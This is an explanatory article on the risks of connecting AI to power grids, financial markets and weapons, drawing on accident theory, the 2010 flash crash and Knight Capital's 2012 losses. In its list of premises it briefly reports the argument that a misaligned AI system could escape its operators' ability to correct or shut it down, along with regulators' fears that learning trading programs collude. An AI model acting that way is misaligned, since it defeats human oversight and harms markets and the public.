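# Connecting AI to Power Grids, Financial Markets and Weapons: The Risks and the Proposed Limits

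## How AI is connected to infrastructure, and the argument against it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help run power grids, trade on financial markets and choose military targets. Some are neural networks that learned their behaviour from data. Others are language-model agents, in which a large language model plans steps and carries them out with software tools. Critics argue that errors in such systems spread faster than people can stop them, and that engineers should limit some of these connections or never make them. Much of this argument is older than modern AI and grew out of research on nuclear accidents and stock markets. Several of the best-documented accidents relevant to it involved ordinary automation rather than AI.

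Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security, such as electricity, water, finance and communications. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as breakers, valves and turbines. It used to be largely separate from office computers, such as those that handle a utility's billing. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in American infrastructure by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), recounts that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The study sees AI repeating this pattern with higher stakes. It says that a model failure at a bank may give a customer a needless fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power. A trading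 program, however, can do much more harm than a false alert. Weapons are not infrastructure in this sense, but armed forces must also decide how much a machine may do by itself.

### Four degrees of connection

The harm an AI system can do to a grid or a market depends largely on what stands between its output and the equipment or the money. The examples below are generic.

| Degree of connection | Power grid | Financial market | Weapons |
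| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline analysis | A model studies past demand to help plan new lines | A bank tests a trading idea on old prices | A model sorts archived satellite photographs |
| Advice to an operator | A control-room screen suggests which generator to start | A program recommends a trade to a trader | A program ranks possible targets for an officer |
| Action after human approval | The system prepares a switching order and sends it once an operator confirms | The program places an order once a trader confirms | The weapon tracks a target and fires once an operator consents |
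| Action without approval | A controller adjusts a battery's output by itself | A program buys and sells by itself within milliseconds | An air-defence system fires at an incoming missile by itself |

A system with a "human in the loop" cannot act until a person approves. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

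The time available to catch a mistake shrinks from the top of the table to the bottom. A bad demand forecast may lead a utility to build the wrong line, but engineers have months to notice. A bad switching command takes effect at once. The categories also overlap in practice, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). If an operator always follows a system's advice, or approves its every action within half a second, the system is close to acting on its own.

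Machines of the kind in the bottom row existed long before AI. A protective relay, the device that orders a breaker to disconnect a faulty power line, acts in a fraction of a second without human approval. Grid engineers decided decades ago that some machines have to work this way. The current dispute is over whether systems that learn should also be allowed to act without approval.

### Perrow's theory of accidents

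The best-known theory of why such systems fail came out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in certain kinds of system. He meant that such accidents, though not necessarily frequent, follow from the design, and that more care and better training will not get rid of them.

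Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island, according to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, which summarises the theory. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a failure in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone had not arrived about two hours in and looked at the problem afresh.

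Perrow traced accidents like this to two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can interact in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a fault in the first stage can cause a confusing problem in the second. Perrow called systems that mostly lack this property, such as assembly lines, "linear". Tight coupling means that the parts affect one another so quickly and directly that there is little time or slack to stop a fault.

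He plotted the two properties on a chart with four quadrants. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so when part of it gives way the rest follows, but the cause is clear. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its parts interact in unexpected ways, but if a teacher is ill, someone else takes the class. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled. Nuclear plants fall in the dangerous quadrant, which combines complexity with tight coupling. There, small failures interact in a way that defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators, and the tight coupling turns the result into a cascading failure, in which each part that fails overloads the next or feeds it false information. The entry lists weapon systems and banking and financial systems among the cases the theory fits. A power grid is clearly tightly coupled, since generation has to match consumption from moment to moment.

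A system's position on the chart can change. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow flight lanes were practical, and the jet engine is simpler, in Perrow's sense, than the piston engine it replaced.

Perrow argues that every safeguard added to reduce risk is also another part that can fail and interact with everything else in its own ways. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give a clearer example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. The same worry applies to software that monitors AI. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*,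 point out that a system that reports only that something has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives a wrong explanation.

Perrow concluded that if a system of this kind could kill hundreds of people in one accident, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled. Proposals to keep AI out of certain control rooms draw on this argument, directly or indirectly.

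One weakness of the theory is that it gives no accident rates. It predicts that accidents will happen eventually, so a century without one would not refute it. The entry also concedes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* were not system accidents in Perrow's sense, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all four. But it does show how luck can produce a misleadingly good safety record. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because each time some other necessary condition was missing, such as an unfavorable wind or a nearby population.

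### The high-reliability reply

In the mid-1980s a group at Berkeley looked for organisations that seemed likely to have had disasters but had not. Karlene Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, describes the first three they studied: the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. All three had excellent safety records, which the researchers attributed more to habits than to equipment. In an emergency, whoever knew most made the decisions, regardless of rank. Staff trained continuously, and on the carriers a second crew member watched what the first one did. If organisations can run hazardous technology this way for decades, accidents are not as inevitable as Perrow thought.

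Roberts acknowledges that the field has never agreed on what counts as a high-reliability organisation. Researchers also mostly choose successful organisations to study, which makes it hard to know whether the same habits are common in organisations that fail. Dulac and colleagues go further, arguing that these systems were never both complex and tightly coupled, the combination Perrow considered dangerous. They say air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, with separate sectors and ample space between aircraft, and that a carrier in peacetime can simply delay a landing. That seems right for those two cases, but it does not address Diablo Canyon, which is missing from the list of studies they criticise and is about as complex and tightly coupled as anything on Perrow's chart.

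They also think Perrow was too gloomy, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy. Engineers can remove a hazard outright, loosen the coupling, or fit interlocks that make a dangerous combination of settings impossible. Some protections work without anyone foreseeing the cause of an accident. A ship, for example, carries lifeboats even though no one has listed all the ways it might sink. This matters for AI because a mechanical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far works equally well against a tired operator's mistake, a software bug and a strange command from a neural network.

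One condition of high reliability is hard to meet with AI, though. Dulac and colleagues quote the original researchers as saying that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", but nobody understands a large neural network that well.

### A feedback loop and a two-second human

Tight coupling is easier to grasp with numbers. Suppose a share price drops by 1 per cent and trading programs sell in response. Their selling causes a further drop equal to some fraction g of the last one, the programs respond to that drop too, and so on. The total fall, as a multiple of the original shock, is

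1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

The shock doubles at g = 0.5 and grows tenfold at g = 0.9. At g = 1, each round is as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit. The same increase in g has a much larger effect near 1: raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 takes the total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 takes the total from 10 to 20. A system can therefore appear stable for years while g slowly rises, then amplify shocks severely after a small further increase.

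If each round takes 10 milliseconds, 200 rounds pass in the two seconds a person takes to react. With g at 0.9, more than 99 per cent of the damage is done after 44 rounds, in less than half a second. With g at 1, the total reaches 201 times the original shock by the time the person reacts. With g at 1.05, it would in theory be over 360,000 times the original shock, though in any real system something would break or run out well before that.

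Faster human reactions would not help much. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many kinds of work nobody can notice a cue and physically react in less than about one second. They searched American stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 per cent lasting less than 1.5 seconds, and found 18,520. The statistical pattern of these events changed as their durations fell below a second. The researchers interpret this as a shift from trading by people and machines to trading by machines alone, which is plausible, although they had no data on who was trading.

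A quantity very similar to g can be estimated from market records. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, studied trading from 1998 to 2010 in a popular futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. In their model, every price change either comes from outside, as with news, or follows from an earlier price change, and n is the average number of further changes that each one directly triggers. They estimated n at about 0.3 in 1998 and above 0.7 from 2007. By the same sum as for g, one piece of news led to about 1.4 price changes in all in 1998 and about 3.3 from 2007. The match with g is imperfect because n counts price changes and ignores their size, and the figures are now old.

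The worked example holds g fixed, but in real markets it changes. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), a later study of these very fast events, found that liquidity plays the dominant part in them. Liquidity is the supply of people and programs ready to take the other side of a trade. When it shrinks, the same sale moves the price further, which means g rises during the fall.

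### Learned systems and fixed programs

None of this requires AI. Fixed programs, whose rules a programmer wrote, can also form feedback loops. Training creates a learned system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well on examples, so no one writes the rules. This leads to four differences that matter for infrastructure.

A neural network's reasoning is opaque. When a conventional program fails, an investigator can usually find the line of code responsible, even if it takes weeks, but a neural network's failure can't be traced to a line of code in this way. Williams and Yampolskiy, who apply both accident theories to AI, expect that giving AI components a broader role will make whole systems harder for their operators to understand and so cause more normal accidents.

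Learned systems also make odd errors on inputs unlike those they trained on. Williams and Yampolskiy cite image classifiers that did well on all the usual tests but failed when someone altered a single pixel. They also describe an experiment on a program that had learned by trial and error, in which researchers deliberately searched for bad conditions instead of adding random noise and found failures that ordinary testing would almost never have revealed. Such errors are a problem for a grid, where the states that matter most are emergencies. The grid usually works, so emergencies are rare in the training data.

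Another problem is drift, which engineers encountered in the 1970s and 1980s with adaptive controllers. These controllers continually re-estimate the behaviour of the plant they control. During a long quiet spell, the incoming signal carries too little information to keep the estimates accurate, so they drift. Eventually the controller starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides enough information to correct the estimates, and the system settles again, leaving the operators with no idea what happened. Designers could not foresee this behaviour, called "bursting", because it appeared only when the controller was running the real plant.

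A system that has stopped learning can go wrong in a similar way when conditions change or when the supplier replaces it with a new version. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one such update can change how a whole group of agents behaves, and recommends retesting any agent that receives one. It also notes that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system, a point Perrow would have recognised.

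The last difference is that many users may depend on one model. A hundred utilities that rent the same forecasting model may all make the same mistake in the same minute, which is a correlated failure, whereas their mistakes would partly cancel if each wrote its own forecasting rules. In the simulated market that Johnson and colleagues use in their theory, the typical size of price swings grows with the square root of the number of traders when there are plenty of different strategies, but with the number itself when traders crowd into a few. For 10,000 traders, that is roughly the difference between swings of 100 and 10,000, in the same arbitrary units. The simulated traders are very simple, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls the same hazard "strong coupling" in AI agents, where agents that are too close and too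 similar pass on bad behaviour faster.

Ordinary software can also be widespread, and one faulty update can disable it everywhere. With a learned model, though, users may have no way to find the shared flaw before it causes a failure.

### The argument as a list of premises

An early statement of the full case came from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which they wrote at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It is now a historical document, from a time when AI had much less to do with running anything, but most later versions follow the same lines. Put as premises, the argument goes:

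1. Errors will occur. Testing cannot cover every situation, and strong performance does not rule out hidden flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues mention KataGo, a Go-playing program far stronger than most people, which amateurs could beat consistently once researchers had found a weakness in it.
2. Errors spread, through tight coupling, feedback and shared models.
3. They outrun supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a "flash war", in which automated defences on two sides answer a false alarm and then each other before anyone can step in.
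4. Competition pushes adoption. A military leader who expects a 99 per cent chance of losing a war without some dangerous system may accept a 10 per cent chance that the system brings catastrophe.
5. Dependence makes disconnection costly. Once AI is enmeshed in a power grid, switching it off becomes a threat to the power supply.
6. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its operators did not intend, would gain real power through the connection. At the extreme this is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the system.

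The conclusion is that some connections should have strict limits and others should not exist.

The premises about error, spread and speed come from Perrow's theory and some arithmetic. They apply to any fast automation, but matter most for systems that act without approval. Competition and dependence explain why nobody would undo a bad connection later. Dependence can build up even around a system that only gives advice, if the staff who could manage without it retire. People who find the premise about misalignment far-fetched can still accept all the premises listed before it. Taking it seriously, though, gives a reason to worry even about slow, loosely coupled systems, which pose little danger according to accident theory.

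Hendrycks and colleagues based their own recommendation mainly on the danger of becoming dependent on AI. They advised against deploying it wherever shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible, such as in critical infrastructure, until its safety "has been conclusively demonstrated". Much of the software already in power stations would probably fail that very high standard. Their evidence was also thin on the most important point, AI in control of infrastructure. It consisted of analogies, such as the stock market crash of 2010, and invented scenarios.

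The dependence premise has held up best. Pendleton and colleagues, writing in December 2026, say that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, that it will leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time, and that fixing problems later may be prohibitively expensive. Robert Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, says that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor its effects, though Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells such monitoring. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards built in now, while that is still cheap, but they do not conclude that utilities should keep AI out. The dependence premise is therefore compatible with a milder policy, and the case for "never connect" also needs either the misalignment premise or doubt that the safeguards would work well.

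Supporters of connection object that critics compare AI with perfection instead of with the people and programs that run these systems today. Those people and programs also make mistakes. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training and made the accident worse, and an ill-prepared night shift ran the fatal test at Chernobyl. A controller that wastes less fuel or balances a grid more closely brings benefits every day, while the accidents critics fear may never happen. Supporters also cite the need for defence. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report of November 2026 based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, says that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. It recommends putting AI-enabled defences inside operational technology. On this view,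 the premise about speed also supports connection, because a defence that has to wait two seconds for a person falls 200 rounds behind.

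## The flash crash of 2010 and the Knight Capital losses of 2012

Two American market failures are the best-documented cases of automated trading moving too fast for the people in charge of it, and both centred on programs that followed fixed rules. On 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain either move. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier.

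### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs released joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Their account starts with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Its value follows the index, so a fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day.

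Prices had been falling since the morning on worries about European debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time the mutual fund group Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year the group had made a sale of similar size using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole order on 6 May.

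A volume rule makes sense when heavy trading means plenty of buyers, which is usually the case but wasn't that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. By 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they started selling them. Few others wanted to buy, so they sold largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program counted all these trades as volume, so its nine per cent rule raised its target by more than 2,400 contracts, over ten times the number the high-frequency traders had added to their holdings.

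By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 buy orders were left in the E-mini market, under 1 per cent of the depth at the start of the day. At that moment the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds.

A stop order is a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each one that executes can push the price down to the next. If a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the exchange pauses trading in it, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction like the one that opens each day then sets a new price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices steadied and began to rise. The selling program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51 as the market recovered.

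The trouble in individual shares was only starting. Traders who profit from small gaps between futures and shares had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had built automatic pauses into their systems so that staff could check the data after a sudden move. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the individual firm, but so many took effect at about the same time that they removed the buyers from the market.

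Some sell orders then met the only bids left, which were placeholder quotes as low as one cent that market makers had posted to meet a formal duty to quote a price. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consultancy Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000 against a placeholder offer to sell.

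Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary investors' orders. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. The cut-off for cancellation was 60 per cent, so investors who had sold at half price could not have their trades cancelled.

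The broad indices fell 5 to 6 per cent in those few minutes, to lows 9 to 10 per cent below their opening levels. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, then a little above 10,000, lost about 500 or 600 points in the sudden fall. The 1,000-point drop that retellings often place within five minutes was roughly its loss on the day at the lowest point.

### The dispute over the cause

When the joint report came out, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". In public discussion, people mostly looked for one anyway, and high-frequency traders were the obvious candidates.

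Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the account on each side. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, because these traded the most while keeping their holdings small. On the three days before the crash, these accounts did about 34 per cent of all trading. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The high-frequency traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they were far too small to absorb the difference.

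The researchers also measured, second by second, how these traders' holdings moved with prices. They found that the pattern barely changed as prices fell, though it did change for slower market makers. On normal days the fast traders often bought the last contracts available at the old price just before the price rose, which earns money but does little to steady a market. They did much the same on 6 May. On this evidence, they did not start the crash or do anything special to stop it. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further. Keeping holdings small protected each firm, but it also meant that none of them would hold on until buyers came back.

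This is good evidence on who traded with whom, but it does not cover orders that never executed. It is also not fully independent of the joint report, which drew on an early version of the same analysis.

Spoofing means placing orders with no intention of trading, to mislead others about supply or demand. In April 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, with spoofing for years, including on the day of the crash. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps away from the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. On 6 May the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times and traded only 81 contracts. At their height these orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the order book.

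Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and accepted penalties of more than $38 million. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention because of his "extraordinary cooperation", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in jail.

Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. This is weaker evidence about the crash than it sounds, because findings agreed to in a settlement are not tested at trial. The timing also weakens the prosecution's account. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. Eastern, about two minutes before the steepest fall began, though the orders may already have scared buyers away. Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the full order book and found that imbalances so far from the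 current price had almost no effect on later prices. They think it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash, and that market conditions and the Waddell & Reed sale explain it well enough. They concede that some programs may have been tracking imbalances of exactly this kind, which nobody outside the firms running them can check.

The joint report did not mention Sarao, but this is weak evidence that he played no part. James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's work on the report, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that investigators had the whole order book but did not look for spoofing. The official account still seems the best one, with Sarao as a possible minor contributor. An essay in Nautilus questions the focus on either trigger, because modern markets, like nuclear plants, are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. By Perrow's reasoning, something else would sooner or later have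 set off a crash in a market in that state. If one man with a modest program could cause the crash, the market was even more fragile than the official account implies.

### One server at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

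Knight's order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to track when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight's programmers reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On updated servers, "yes" would start the new code instead. A technician copied that code to only seven of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring such a check.

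When trading opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, the eighth server still treated "yes" as an instruction to run Power Peg. Without the counter, it could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

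Knight's eventual loss averaged a little over $10 million per minute of trading, or about $170,000 a second, though the total also depended on the prices at which Knight could unwind its positions.

From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

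Knight's senior staff saw the problem as soon as trading began, because positions were piling up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen did not show that limit or sound an alarm, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. The account held several kinds of trade, so staff could not tell where the positions were coming from. Knight also had no procedure for halting a malfunctioning router. Its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This brought Power Peg back on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is often a good first response to a software failure.

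The two-second reaction time in the previous section's worked example was therefore a minor part of the problem. The supervisors noticed at once, but then spent most of an hour trying to understand what they were seeing, even though they had readable code and the people who maintained it. Engineers would find a neural network much harder to diagnose, which strengthens the case for a kill switch that someone can use before anyone knows the cause.

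### A failure between firms and a failure inside one

Knight's losses came from a fault in its own software that a second technician could have found in minutes. Other firms' programs kept trading normally. Prices moved by more than 10 per cent in 37 stocks where Knight did over half the trading, and some investors paid too much or received too little. But Knight bore most of the loss, and within a year it had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

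Much of this was carelessness, but the chain of causes also has something of Perrow's interactive complexity. Knight retired a function, moved a counter and reused a setting years apart, and each change was harmless at the time.

Nobody could have found the fault behind the flash crash by inspecting one firm. The selling program followed its volume rule, the fast traders kept their holdings small, and the firms that withdrew were obeying their own safety limits. The danger came from how these rules interacted when traders were already nervous, and only an exchange or a regulator could have seen or stopped that. This is a problem for any policy that relies on AI developers and users testing their own systems. Good testing would probably catch a failure like Knight's, but a bank could test its trading model thoroughly and honestly and still learn little about how a hundred other banks' models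 will respond to it.

### Bands, halts, limits and stop functions

Regulators responded quickly to the flash crash. In May 2010, Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, told a Senate committee that the exchanges were working on a limit to how far a single share's price could move before trading in it paused. In the first version, if an S&P 500 share moved 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it paused for another five. This pause came too late to prevent the trades at bad prices that triggered it. Price bands later replaced this system.

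| Safeguard | What sets it off | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price band for one share (from 2013) | An order would trade too far from the average price of the last five minutes, typically 5 per cent for a large company | The trade cannot take place. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt (present levels from 2013) | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes at the first two levels, and for the rest of the day at the third |
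| Pre-trade limit (from 2011) | An order looks wrong, or would take a customer or the firm over a set credit or capital limit | The broker's system blocks it before it reaches an exchange |
| Stop function | Staff or software detect that a program is misbehaving | The firm halts the program and cancels its outstanding orders |

With a 5 per cent band in place, Accenture's shares could not have fallen from about $40 to one cent in three minutes. The band would have blocked the first trades below about $38, and a pause would have given buyers time to return.

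Market-wide trading halts were introduced after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, which the flash crash did not quite reach. Even if it had, trading would have continued, because the rules then did not require a halt for a fall of that size after 2:30 in the afternoon.

Pre-trade limits were already compulsory when Knight failed. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate for it in March 2012. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether other systems could cause similar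 errors. The SEC (2013) later brought what it called its first enforcement action under the rule, and Knight paid $12 million, about as much as it had lost in an average 70 seconds of trading on 1 August.

One lesson for other brokers in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, is that they should have controls to halt a system that behaves abnormally. European Union law has been more explicit since 2018, requiring a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately as an emergency measure.

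### How well the safeguards have worked

The five-second pause in Chicago is probably the most cited success of any market safeguard, and prices did turn almost as soon as it ended. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that during the crash, trade reports for a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later with no sign that they were old. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust their data again. The researchers call this explanation tentative, and the pause may have helped clear up the delays. Still, the case for short pauses relies heavily on this one recovery, which has two possible explanations.

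In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. British regulators later found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices dropped briefly. Hard pre-trade limits prevented most of the damage. The software had also shown a pop-up with 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without reading them all, and like Knight's 97 emails, the warnings did not stop the error.

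Price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. That day the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. Such a fund holds a basket of shares, and its price stays close to the value of the basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They could not do this safely while some of the shares were paused or slow to open. Some funds fell more than 30 per cent, although the S&P 500 was never down much more than 5 per cent. The bands prevented one-cent trades, but they also broke links between prices that traders relied on, which is the sort of trouble Perrow expected from added safeguards.

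The market-wide halt went unused under its present rules until March 2020, when the pandemic triggered it on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the fall did not reach the second level on any of those days, though the index closed 12 per cent down on the 16th. A halt gives buyers time to find money and decide on a price, but prices can still fall afterwards if the bad news remains.

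Some economists worry that halts can bring on the falls they are meant to contain, which is known as the magnet effect. An investor who expects trading to stop after a 7 per cent fall has a reason to sell at 5 or 6, while selling is still possible, and those sales bring the halt closer. China provided an example in January 2016, when it introduced rules that paused the market after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after 7. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later it fell 5 per cent within about a quarter of an hour, paused, reopened, and reached 7 per cent within a couple of minutes. The regulator suspended the rules that night. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, but the two limits were so close together that the rules very likely added to the rush.

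An American working group of exchanges and trading firms looked for the same effect in the halts of March 2020 and saw no clear sign of it. This is limited evidence, because the exchanges were partly judging their own rules and three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to develop. Still, the American levels are much further apart than China's were.

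### Pausing a market and undoing its trades

All these safeguards act on orders and prices, so they would also work on a learned system. A capital limit enforced outside the program would have stopped Power Peg even if no one knew what Power Peg was. Knight's arrangement was weaker because it had a limit on a monitoring screen but relied on a person to act on it.

Markets are also unusually easy to stop. Trading in a share can pause for 15 minutes without changing the share itself, but a hospital cannot wait that long for electricity. Stopping a trading program does not undo its trades, however. After Knight's router stopped sending orders, the firm still held billions of dollars of positions that it had to close.

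Exchanges can cancel trades as well, and in 2010 they cancelled thousands. They were much stricter with Knight, because by then they had clearer rules about which trades counted as errors. They cancelled its trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by 30 per cent or more, and Schapiro declined to go further. Every cancelled trade takes something away from the other party, who may have bought in good faith and already resold the shares.

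## Trading programs that learn, and what regulators fear from them

The programs in the flash crash and at Knight Capital followed rules that people had written. Many trading firms now also use programs that learn their own rules from past data or by trial and error. Regulators worry that such programs could learn to stop competing with one another, and that firms relying on the same few models could all sell at once. Most of the evidence for both worries comes from simulated markets.

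### What AI does in markets in 2026

Firms use machine learning to forecast prices, measure risk and execute large orders in pieces that move the price as little as possible. A quantitative hedge fund typically has one team that produces forecasts and another that turns them into orders. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, report that hedge funds often train execution programs in simulated markets before using them to trade with real money. They add that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards it gets.

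The share of trading done by programs that learn is unclear. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that trading based on machine learning makes up 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other large markets. That looks too high, because estimates for all automated trading, including programs that follow fixed rules, have been in the same range for over a decade.

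Language models have a smaller confirmed role in trading. Private investors ask them for advice, and funds use them to extract trading signals from public information. Agents that place orders by themselves are harder to find outside experiments and advertisements. In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms did not yet seem to be using generative or agentic AI in ways that could threaten the whole financial system (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She expected the risk to grow, possibly fast.

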